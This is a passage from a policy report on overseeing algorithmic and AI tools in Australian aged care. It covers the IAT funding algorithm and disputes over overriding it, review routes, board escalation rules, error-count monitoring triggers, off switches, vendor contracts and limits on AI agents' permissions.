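| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Remainder, with no outcome given | 65 |

These figures give very different "error rates" depending on the denominator. The department changed 132 decisions, which is 59% of the 224 it either affirmed or changed, but only 22% of the 606 requests it finalised. If assessors worked at about the 2024–25 pace of 200,000 assessments a year, the changed decisions would be about 0.1% of all the decisions in those seven months.

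These percentages don't measure the tool's error rate, because the people who ask for review aren't a random sample. A woman whose daughter reads the letter and knows the deadline is much more likely to ask than a man with dementia who lives alone. Some of the 215 people who withdrew may have had good cases and given up.

The outcomes are hard to interpret too. The department may have changed a decision because the assessor entered something wrong, in which case the algorithm worked as designed. It may have affirmed a decision that doesn't suit the person, because its reviewers presumably have to apply the same section of the Rules. The rise since 2024–25 reflects a new program with new funding levels as well as the new tool.

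A proper estimate would need clinicians to assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results. SocialMag reports that the Ombudsman considers an independent clinical evaluation justified.

### What changed during 2026

The government has made it easier to correct inputs and ask for review, but it hasn't restored the override.

A priority assessment pathway for people with motor neurone disease was announced on 3 June, after the IAT had repeatedly underrated the urgency of their cases. The diagnosis alone triggers the pathway.

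The 29 June edition of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) introduced a function that lets a delegate return an assessment to the assessor for amendment. In The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, an expert called the editing function a workaround. In July the department announced that assessors could send it results that seemed wrong. Liao described this as an escalation pathway for complex cases, in which assessors can change what goes into the system but the algorithm still sets the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network (OPAN), which supports people in disputes about their care, called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted clearer routes of appeal.

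These changes would be enough if most wrong results came from wrong inputs. The department has blamed assessors' inputs for inappropriate results, and independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point" (The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*). The department is probably right about some cases. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the Ombudsman found the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications they needed. But nobody has published how many wrong results come from wrong inputs, and better inputs can't help someone whose condition the formula handles badly.

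Editing can also become a hidden override. Suppose an assessor is sure that a client needs level 5, but the algorithm returns level 4. If the assessor can change the answers but not the result, she may be tempted to change "needs some help to dress" to "can't dress alone". The client gets the right funding, but the client's record is wrong, and anyone who later checks the algorithm against it will conclude that the algorithm was right.

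#### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman's report, released on 26 October 2026, concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The report made ten recommendations. The main one was to change the law so that delegates could substitute a decision when the algorithm's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act.

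The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so Anderson's statement that many outcomes were inappropriate can't be based on a measured rate. In April, MND Australia, the national motor neurone disease organisation, had warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) about an inquiry that considered complaints without examining the algorithm.

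The government and the Ombudsman also disagree about testing. In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The trial produced useful data, but it couldn't show how the final algorithm would perform when assessors had no power to correct it.

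They also disagree about transparency. In an internal email of October 2025, an official argued that the algorithm "is not a black box model" because outside experts could examine it, but acknowledged that the Rules didn't contain the regression equations (formulas fitted to data) behind the compounding factors. A year later the Ombudsman called the IAT a "technological black box". Even a formula simple enough for an expert to check can be a black box to people who have never seen it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

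#### The comparison with Robodebt

Critics often compare the IAT to Robodebt, a federal scheme whose automated system miscalculated many welfare debts. They include Peter Willcocks, who sits on the government's aged care advisory panel. The comparison is fair in that both systems affected people who had little chance of checking the calculation. But Robodebt's method for calculating debts was wrong, whereas nobody has yet measured how often the IAT produces wrong results.

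The Ombudsman's comparison with Robodebt is narrower and harder to rebut, because it does not depend on whether the algorithm is accurate. He found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. The first was that automated decisions should come with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The second was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions.

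#### The Senate and the government's plans

A Senate committee's interim report in November 2026 made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms (HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). The committee was also concerned about the government's priority mechanism for people with complex needs, introduced only weeks earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

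The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, had already introduced a bill for this purpose. It would let qualified assessors change a result, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and entitle people assessed since 1 November 2025 to reassessment if they believe the algorithm was wrong. According to an online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. The committee called for the same change in November, which suggests that it still wasn't law.

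The government prefers a narrower remedy. On 16 October it announced a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both the classification and priority mechanisms, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027. Late in 2026, the four powers over ongoing home support looked like this:

| Power | Who has it |
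| --- | --- |
| Correct the inputs | The assessor, if a delegate returns the assessment. A delegate can also request a correction within 42 days of the decision |
| Ask for review | The older person or a registered supporter, within 28 days of receiving the notice. Assessors can also refer complex cases to the department |
| Substitute a decision | Apparently nobody, unless the law changes |
| Stop the tool | The government, probably by changing the Rules |

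### The case for a fixed result

The best argument for the government's position is that human assessors are inconsistent. Two people with the same needs could get different levels because one had a generous assessor or a son who argued well. An algorithm assigns the same level to the same answers in Hobart and Broome. If it turns out to be wrong about a group of people, the department can correct the formula once, whereas it would have to retrain thousands of assessors if they made the same mistake.

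The other main argument against letting assessors change the result is the budget. According to HeadTopics, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026, and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. If assessors moved one in ten of the 390,000 up a level, it would cost an extra $207 million to $780 million a year, approximately. Unless the government added money, people still in the queue, who have no assessor to speak for them when these decisions are made, would wait longer.

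This argument is currently weaker than it looks. The government underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to figures the MP Rebekha Sharkie cited in Parliament. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity. If he is right, the shortage is of care workers rather than money, and extra hours for one client could still mean fewer for another. But Sharkie also cited figures from Ageing Australia suggesting that the sector could have served 30,000 more people.

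### The case for clinical discretion

An algorithm can be consistent but inaccurate, like a scale that always reads three kilograms too light. The Hindustan Times article suggests that the algorithm may systematically set lower levels than experts would, and may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs. If so, its consistency would make the problem worse, because the same kinds of people would lose out every time.

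Motor neurone disease, for example, progressively paralyses people, sometimes within months, so someone who can walk to the kitchen at the interview may need a hoist by the time her funding arrives. An assessor who knows the disease can plan for that, but an algorithm that scores current abilities will probably give her a similar rating to someone with a bad knee. A trial of 22,002 people would have included very few with any one rare disease.

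The government's special pathway helps people with that diagnosis but leaves out people with other fast-moving conditions. Even if the government kept adding diseases to the list, it could still miss patients with unusual combinations of illnesses. Giving reviewers discretion suits such cases because it doesn't require anyone to predict them.

People also need to be able to contest a decision. A family can't easily argue with a result if they don't know which answers led to it. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners called human oversight, transparency and review essential. If the reviewer has to apply the same criteria, an appeal can only check whether the assessor filled in the form correctly.

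Delay can also do harm. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists long waits, co-payments and flaws in the IAT among the settings that are "all too often accelerating decline". It doesn't separate the tool's effect from that of the other settings.

### An override with reasons and an audit

A compromise rule would keep the algorithm but let a qualified delegate substitute a different level. The delegate would have to record the reasons, the system would store both results, and someone would audit a sample of the decisions. The software can already prompt for a reason, so the technical change would probably be small. Three hypothetical cases show where the rule would work.

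A client has a fast-moving disease. The algorithm gives her level 3, and every input is correct. The delegate substitutes level 6, citing a neurologist's letter about how quickly the client is likely to decline. The rule works well for her, whether or not her disease is on a government list.

If one delegate raised the level for 40 of her 100 clients while her colleagues raised it for about five, auditors would notice within months and could check whether her clients are sicker. But someone has to do the audit, and the Ombudsman found that the department hadn't enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations.

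Suppose two women have the same needs and get the same low result from the assessment tool. One has a son who brings a folder of medical letters, and the delegate raises her level, while the other lives alone and keeps her low level. An audit of overrides would find nothing wrong, because the first woman's file is well documented and the second woman has no override to check. To detect this unequal treatment, auditors would also have to sample low results that nobody changed.

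The middle rule is better than a ban on overrides if the audit covers unchanged results as well as changed ones. The department could measure the rule's effect on the budget by adding up how many levels delegates raised and lowered. It could also use overrides to find where the algorithm fails. If delegates had been able to record "motor neurone disease, declining fast" as a reason, the department could have spotted the pattern in its own data instead of hearing about it from patients and campaigners.

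The rule's success would still depend on whether delegates override the algorithm mainly when it is wrong, which clinicians don't always do. A sensible start would be to limit overrides to clinically qualified delegates and compare a random sample of their decisions with independent assessments.

### Overrides for a provider's own tools

A provider has much less reason than the government to forbid overrides. When a nurse moves a resident up the morning list, it costs ten minutes of her time, not thousands of dollars a year. The invented home could assign three of the powers like this, and leave the power to stop a tool to management:

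| Tool | Who corrects the inputs | Who can ask for review | Who substitutes a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily summary | Any staff member who sees a missing or wrong note | Any staff member, the resident or her family | The nurse, who rewrites the summary |
| Deterioration score | The nurse, who enters new observations | Any staff member, the resident or her family | The nurse, who changes the order of her visits |
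| Antipsychotic suggestion | The nurse, who corrects the record of symptoms or doses | The nurse, the resident or his substitute decision-maker | The nurse can decline the dose. Only a prescriber can change the order |
| Night roster | The manager, who updates residents' needs and staff leave | Any care worker | The manager, who adds a fifth worker |

The home should then check that these powers exist both on paper and in the software. The job seekers' system and the IAT failed in opposite ways, so reading the policy isn't enough. Someone should log in as a night nurse, try to change a result in a training copy, and see whether the change is still there after the next automatic update. A nurse's override will last less than a day if the deterioration software recalculates every morning and puts the resident back at the bottom of the list.

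An override can be easier to make in one direction than the other. The home could let any care worker add a resident to the nurse's list, but require a registered nurse to remove someone the score flagged. Missing a visit could leave a sick resident without help, which is worse than wasting a few minutes on an unnecessary one.

Taylor Fry's review also has a lesson for providers that rely on a vendor's trial. If nurses in the trial could overrule the tool, the results measure the nurses and the tool together, so they don't show what happens when a home removes the override or nurses become too busy to use it. A provider should therefore treat removing the override as a major change and refer it to whoever originally approved the tool.

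### When a client's classification looks wrong

A home care provider can't change a client's funding level, but its staff may see her several times a week and often have the best evidence of what she needs. Suppose a fictional client, Mrs Petrov, has funding for five hours of help a week, and her care workers think she needs nine. The provider could do the following:

1. Ask Mrs Petrov for her decision notice and support plan, and compare them with her care records. The assessor may have recorded that she showers alone when a care worker helps her every morning.
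2. If a fact is wrong, tell the assessment organisation immediately. A delegate has 42 days from the original decision to request a correction.
3. If the facts are right but the level seems too low, help her or her registered supporter ask the department in writing for a review. They have 28 days from the day she receives the notice.
4. If her needs have grown since the assessment, ask for a support plan review, which can lead to a reassessment.
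5. Ask the assessment organisation whether her case qualifies for the pathway for complex cases, the motor neurone disease pathway or, once it opens, the route for exceptional circumstances.
6. Offer to put her in touch with an independent advocate through OPAN.

She shouldn't wait for the result of a correction request before she asks for a review. If the organisation takes six weeks to refuse the correction, the 28 days will probably have passed.

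The provider should send records as well as opinions, because it earns more if Mrs Petrov's level rises, so a reviewer may discount its view. Useful evidence includes dates of falls, weights, missed medicines and how long each visit actually took. "Four falls since 2 March, two of them in the shower" is much harder to dismiss than "Mrs Petrov needs more support".

Mrs Petrov's funding level doesn't determine how much risk she is in. If she isn't safe to shower alone this week, the provider still has to escalate that risk to a nurse or her doctor while the department considers her request. The provider may also have to rearrange her five hours so a care worker is there for every shower, and tell her and her family plainly which other help the funding no longer covers.

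## When a tool should go to senior management or the board

A nurse who can override a score still has no say in whether the home should use the software. That question calls for tool escalation before the first use, when the tool or its use changes, and when monitoring shows problems.

The provider should decide in advance which level of the organisation approves each tool. In the invented home, the manager could approve low-risk tools such as the activities calendar, the clinical governance committee medium-risk ones and the executive high-risk ones. The governing body would approve these rules and reserve a few uses for itself, such as software that suggests restrictive practices. Having it approve every tool would be impractical. If it met every two months, tools would wait a month on average for a decision, and directors would spend meeting time on low-risk tools.

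### Before first use

The Australian government's policy for its own agencies has one of the clearest escalation rules. DTA requires an agency to start its impact assessment at the design stage, then finish it and apply the agreed safeguards before deployment. If the inherent risk is high, the agency must report the use to its "accountable official", with the reasons for the rating, the proposed safeguards and the remaining risks. It must also put the use under a designated board or a senior executive. For a medium rating, it only has to consider doing so. Most departments have no board of directors, so "board" presumably means an internal one. Three of the invented home's four tools rated high, so under this rule a senior executive or a board would oversee them.

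New South Wales requires state agencies to refer any system rated high or critical to a committee of independent experts and public servants, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. The committee only advises, and the agency still makes the decision and is accountable for it. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* explains that the agency's answers to the assessment questions determine which requirements apply, so the agency doesn't choose them. In an example from NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, a public chatbot for people applying for government services would be rated high risk, which triggers privacy, legal, cyber security and accessibility checks as well as the referral.

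Providers should copy that feature, because a manager who wants a tool shouldn't also decide whether anyone else needs to review it. The manager could still answer the questions too optimistically, so someone else should check the answers.

The New South Wales scheme isn't retrospective. Western Australia's covers existing tools and simple rules-based automation, according to iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks*. The Western Australian approach suits an aged care provider better because many of its tools will be older than its policy.

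The main American guidance is less specific about who decides. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by a hospital accreditation body and a coalition of health organisations, asks hospitals to keep the governing body updated on AI use, outcomes and potential adverse events, but it doesn't set a rating at which a tool must go to the board. In 2026 CHAI added eight governance playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for American hospitals and health systems. The certification covers the organisation's governance rather than individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, so a certified hospital could still have a poor tool.

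#### The evidence for approval

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that the people who want to use a tool prepare the case for it and that a separate team, with no shared members if possible, review the case. The first group should include someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the technology, even if a vendor supplies the tool. Their case should include:

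- the intended use and known limitations
- test results, ideally from the provider's own patients and workflow
- a monitoring plan, with the thresholds that will trigger action
- a plan for pausing the tool, and for how staff will work without it
- the names of the people responsible for each of these.

Bryan Health, an American health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, first decides whether a proposal needs a full review. If it does, five groups (clinical, IT and security, legal, quality, and data) each ask their own 12 questions. The first step matters because 60 questions seem reasonable for software that suggests sedatives but excessive for an activities calendar.

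Duke Health, in North Carolina, requires more evidence as more people use an AI task. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes its rules for reusable tasks in a language-model tool that searches and summarises patient records. A clinician may use a personal task if she reviews the output every time. Before about 6 to 20 people can use a task, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety. Approval for the whole health system also requires continuing automated checks, and major findings are reported to the governance body.

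Thirty runs is a sensible minimum, but it can't reliably detect rare faults. If 0.5% of outputs are faulty, there is an 86% chance that all 30 will be clean (0.995 to the 30th power). Even a tool with a 9% fault rate would show no faults about 6% of the time. Approval on this evidence should therefore cover a small group of users and require further checks.

A provider can learn a lot about a tool before it asks for approval. The DTA exempts early experiments from its policy if they do not commit the agency to anything, risk harming anyone, or create new privacy or security risks. Under a similar rule, the hypothetical home could test its summary tool on made-up notes without approval, but it would need approval before using real residents' notes.

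### When something changes

An approval covers a particular version of a tool, used for a particular purpose on particular people. DTA requires agencies to re-validate the assessment after a material change in scope, usage or operation, and advises them to watch for changes made by vendors. In New South Wales, agencies must run the assessment again whenever the features, data, purpose or decision context change. The invented home could handle the main kinds of change like this:

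| Change | Example | Evidence | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New version | The vendor replaces the language model behind the summaries | Both versions summarise the same 100 days of old notes, and a nurse compares them | The tool's owner, or the committee if the new version omits more |
| New purpose | The doctor starts to use the deterioration score to cancel visits | A new assessment | Whoever approved the tool |
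| New residents | The home opens a unit for younger people with brain injuries | Results from similar people, or a trial in which staff don't see the scores | The clinical governance committee |
| More autonomy | The roster takes effect without the manager's confirmation | A new assessment, and a record of how often she used to change the roster | One level above whoever approved the tool |

The home should make each decision before the change takes effect. Urgent security fixes are a reasonable exception, if someone checks the outputs within two working days.

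Several small updates can add up to a large change, even if each looks harmless. The owner should compare each new version with both the previous version and the one the home approved.

The harder problem is noticing that something has changed. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that most health systems now have good checks before a launch but much weaker ones 18 months later. It also reports that no committee reviews AI features switched on inside existing business software. Joyce and colleagues advise reassigning responsibilities when people change jobs. Otherwise, the vendor's update notices may go to someone who has left.

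### When monitoring shows trouble

Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds, and the action that follows each one, before deployment. The South Australian camera trial shows why the plan should also name the person who has to act.

A tool with a low error rate can still cause a lot of harm if it is used often. Suppose a provider uses software that writes 400 notes a day across its four homes, and 0.5% of them have a fault that matters. The vendor could truthfully call the software 99.5% accurate, but it would produce two faulty notes a day, or about 60 a month. If one faulty note in 30 contributes to a serious error in someone's care, the provider would average two serious errors a month.

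#### A trigger based on a count

Even if the software stays the same, the number of errors will vary by chance. If the errors are independent and average λ a month, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k in one month:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If a tool averages two errors a month (λ = 2), the probabilities of zero to five errors in a month are 13.5%, 27.1%, 27.1%, 18.0%, 9.0% and 3.6%. These total 98.3%, so six or more errors would occur by chance in about 1.7% of months. The provider could reasonably send the tool for executive review whenever it records six or more errors in a month.

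| True average per month | Chance of six or more in a month | Average wait for the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (normal) | 1.7% | 60 months |
| 4 | 21% | 5 months |
| 6 | 55% | Just under 2 months |

One tool that raises a false alarm about once every five years is manageable. But a provider that monitored 20 such tools would get about four false alarms a year, so the executive should expect some reviews to find nothing wrong.

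The trigger is also slow. If the error rate doubles, the executive won't hear about it for almost five months on average. Lowering the trigger to five errors cuts that to less than three months but produces a false alarm about every 19 months. The provider could also add up the errors over a quarter. A single quarterly check with a trigger of 11 errors has a 65% chance of catching a doubled rate and a 4% chance of a false alarm, compared with 52% and 5% for three monthly checks with a trigger of six.

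Other providers can't copy the trigger of six, because it depends on the average number of serious errors in normal use. A single home that averages one serious error every two months would get a similar rate of false alarms with a trigger of three. The assumption that errors are independent can also be wrong. One bad update may damage ten notes in a morning, and an outbreak of flu may raise the count because more residents are ill. The review has to find out which of these happened.

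The trigger only detects change, so if two serious errors a month was already too many, it will not respond while the count stays at two. Whoever approves the tool should therefore state what level of serious errors is acceptable.

#### Errors that nobody reports

Suppose a careful audit found the average of two serious errors a month, but staff report only half of such errors in ordinary use. If the true rate then triples to six a month, the provider records about three, and the chance of reaching the trigger in a given month is 8% instead of 55%. But if the average came from ordinary reports, and training then doubles the share of errors that staff report, the count will rise to four even though the software is no worse.

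Joyce and colleagues list several reasons why people miss or misattribute these events, including that patients seldom see the software and staff may not know that a tool is part of their work. Duke Health added an AI flag to its ordinary incident form. When someone uses the flag, a clinician with AI expertise and a monitor from the governance team join the normal safety review, and serious events go to the AI governance leaders. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that quality monitoring can't rely on later audits or user complaints alone. In the invented home, a nurse could check ten random summaries a week against the original notes, which would produce a figure that doesn't depend on complaints.

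#### One death

The executive should hear the same day about any death or serious injury that a tool may have contributed to, regardless of the tool's overall error count. A count of serious errors treats a death like any other event, so a month with one death and no other errors would look better than average. One death doesn't prove that the tool is faulty, but another resident could be at risk that night, and the evidence may soon disappear. The provider needs to save the output, the software version and a record of what staff saw before the next update. It may also have only a day to report the incident to the regulator.

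The reviewers should not be the people who chose the tool. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a standing review group modelled on the meetings where hospital doctors discuss deaths and complications. The group would be independent of AI developers and vendors and would report to the organisation's patient safety or quality body.

### The power to switch a tool off

NSW Health's *Priority area 5* calls for safety mechanisms that allow an AI system to be "overridden, repaired or decommissioned", but it doesn't specify who may use them overnight. The manager of an aged care home could have the authority to stop a tool and let the nurse in charge pause it until the next working day.

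Pausing a tool should require much less evidence than restarting it. A nurse who sees two summaries under the wrong residents' names has enough reason to pause the tool, even if she can't explain the cause. If managers criticise her when the problem turns out to be trivial, the next nurse will probably wait before pausing it. Only the level of the organisation that approved the tool should restart it, after someone has found and fixed the fault.

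Pausing a tool can also do harm. Without the deterioration score, nurses may go back to seeing residents in room order. The substitute plan should therefore be a page that staff can follow without help, and the home should practise it. The home should also check that it can switch the tool off, because an AI feature inside the record system may have no separate switch.

### An escalation table for the invented home

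This table is an illustration, not an official standard. "Level" means the part of the organisation that approves the first use. The decision-maker is the person who must act when the trigger occurs.

| Decision | Level | Trigger | Decision-maker | Deadline | Who may switch it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Daily summary | Clinical governance committee | Two summaries in a month that omit a fall, or a new language model | Committee chair | Five working days, or before the new model starts | Manager. Nurse in charge may pause it |
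| 2. Deterioration score | Executive | 14 missed deteriorations in a month, against an expected seven, or a clear gap between groups of residents | Chief executive, advised by the committee | Two working days | Manager. Nurse in charge may pause it |
| 3. Antipsychotic suggestion | Governing body | Any dose without a valid order or consent, or a rise of a quarter in monthly doses for behaviour | Chief executive, who also informs the board chair | Next working day, with the prompts off until then | Manager or prescriber. Nurse in charge may pause it |
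| 4. Night roster | Executive | Any roster with fewer than five care workers at night, or slower answers to call bells | Chief executive | Before the roster takes effect. Two working days for slower answers | Manager, who returns to the last fixed roster |

The same-day rule for a death or serious injury applies to all four tools. The governing body also gets a quarterly list of approvals, refusals, pauses and missed deadlines.

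The antipsychotic software goes to the governing body because it could increase the use of restraint across the home. Under the roster rule, the manager can't approve the drop from five care workers to four by herself. The threshold of 14 missed deteriorations assumes the sensitive setting, so the home would have to recalculate the threshold if it changed the setting.

### What review committees have done

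Few organisations publish the results of their reviews. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) reports that a 25-member committee at CommonSpirit, an American system of 150 hospitals, had rejected 17 proposed uses of AI by July 2026. The article doesn't give the number of proposals considered, so we can't tell how strict the committee was. The Scottsdale Institute's *Responsible AI Governance in Oncology at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center* (2025) reports that the New York cancer centre's committee registered, evaluated and monitored 26 AI models in its first year. Its work included two trials of note-writing tools and a review of 33 nomograms, which are formulas that predict a patient's outcome. Duke had approved two of its reusable tasks for the whole health system, and the rest stayed with individuals or small groups.

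Health systems have also withdrawn tools. *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that FMOL Health in Louisiana ended its contract for a billing tool before the tool went live because it was far harder to introduce than the vendor had claimed. Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual care navigator for patients.

These figures show that committees sometimes refuse a tool or limit its use, but not that patients were safer as a result. Nobody seems to have compared similar hospitals with and without such a committee.

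### Committees delay useful tools

The worst published delay comes from South Australia, where a health informatics system took five years to get from its first security review to final technical approval in May 2026. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* also reports that the system had been connected to the state's electronic records since May 2022, so the approvals didn't keep it disconnected for all five years.

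Committees seldom record the harm caused by slow approval. If a deterioration tool would prevent one hospital transfer a month, taking six months to approve it allows six avoidable transfers. Intermountain Health, which has 33 American hospitals, aims to get from an idea to a decision in 30 days, but the American Hospital Association gives no figures on how often it does. A provider could adopt the same limit and send late cases to the chief executive. It shouldn't let a high-risk tool start automatically when the committee misses the deadline, because then the busiest committees would let through the most tools without a decision.

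### Boards lack expertise

Most directors can't judge a model's design, but they can ask how many people it harmed last quarter, how the provider knows, and when someone last tested switching it off. If management can't answer, directors have good reason to refuse approval. In their guidance, the Joint Commission and CHAI ask for at least one designated person with technology expertise, ideally in AI, to lead the use of AI tools. That person doesn't have to be a board member.

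Intermountain wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee instead of creating a new committee. The finance committee would then review a billing tool and the quality committee a clinical one, so directors could use what they already know. However, a tool like the roster affects both costs and safety, and each committee might leave it to the other. Shared responsibility is already common. Three-quarters of American hospitals reported that several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI (ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*). Each tool therefore still needs one decision-maker.

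The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Governance and Safety in AI and Digital Innovation* (2026) outlines proposed guidance for boards, executives, managers and clinicians in health organisations. The guidance would also cover residential care facilities.

### Small providers lack staff

In a survey reported by Advisory Board (2025), small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their 2026 IT quality and safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large health systems. A 20-bed aged care home may have no such budget.

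A small aged care home probably doesn't need an AI committee. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that a large health system built up its oversight gradually, and that it probably couldn't have justified a committee before it had several tools to oversee. A small home could discuss its tools at its existing clinical governance meeting and ask a nurse from another provider to review the high-risk ones. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for small health centres, suggests sharing services with similar organisations and offers free templates.

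The home can also use fewer tools. It can't safely use a deterioration model unless it can find someone to check the model four times a year.

### Suppliers withhold data

In the survey Advisory Board reported, 80% of respondents found vendors' AI claims difficult to verify without formal governance. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) also warns that vendors' security, data practices and model integrity are hard to verify. Cedars-Sinai, a large health system in Los Angeles, developed its own tools to monitor models that vendors couldn't validate on its data (Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems shift AI governance as use grows*), but few aged care homes could do the same.

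A provider has the most influence before it signs. The contract could require the supplier to:

- give 30 days' notice of any change that may affect safety, and of any new AI feature
- disclose how it tested the tool, on whom, and what faults it knows about
- hand over the logs within a day of a serious incident
- let the provider switch off the AI without losing the rest of the record system
- accept audits, and return the data when the contract ends.

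Joyce and colleagues recommend asking for notice of version changes and disclosure of known risks, and CHAI lists audit and exit clauses. The time limits are only suggestions. CHAI acknowledges that small organisations have little bargaining power, so a supplier may refuse some of these terms. If it does, the provider can treat the missing information as a risk. For example, CHAI's risk tool gives a product the highest risk rating for data transparency if the buyer can't see anything about its training data. The provider might still buy the product, but for a narrower use and after its own trial.

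### Staff use unapproved tools

A register and an approval process don't stop care workers from using chatbots on their phones. If a provider bans chatbots, a worker who relies on one to phrase her notes in English will probably keep using it and stop mentioning it. She also can't report a wrong word in a note without admitting that she used a chatbot.

The home will learn more if it asks staff what they use and why, and promises not to punish anyone who answers. If several people need help with English, it can approve a secure tool for that purpose within a week or two. Duke's lowest tier is a useful model because it lets clinicians try personal tasks inside an approved system if they review every output. A ban on other chatbots is much fairer once staff have an approved tool. If someone has already put a resident's details into a public chatbot, the executive should hear about it that day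 because it may be a privacy breach.

### Agents that act across systems

An AI agent makes approval harder because it can combine tasks that the provider approved separately. Suppose an agent in an aged care home reads in a summary that a resident has lost weight. It refers her to a dietitian, changes her meal order and moves a care worker to the lunch shift. If someone mistyped the weight, the error has now affected three other systems, and correcting the summary won't reverse those changes.

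Small error rates also add up over several steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has five independent steps, it completes about 95% of tasks correctly. At 40 tasks a day, about two would fail.

The home should therefore approve an agent's permissions one by one. It could let the agent read records and draft referrals but require a nurse to send them. Each new permission would count as an increase in autonomy and need approval from one level above whoever approved the agent. Joyce and colleagues accept that a person may not need to review every output of an agent, provided that human intervention is mandatory at strict risk thresholds.

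The agent also needs its own login. If it works under a nurse's name, nobody can later tell which changes the nurse made. The American Medical Association's *AI moving fast health systems need guardrails* lists identity management among what health systems need before they expand their use of AI.

Monthly counts are too slow for software that can change hundreds of records in an hour. The home could set the agent to pause after 20 changes until a person confirms them. If the agent is stopped halfway through a task, it may have changed the meal order but not sent the referral. The off switch should therefore produce a list of unfinished tasks, and the nurse in charge needs to know where to find it.
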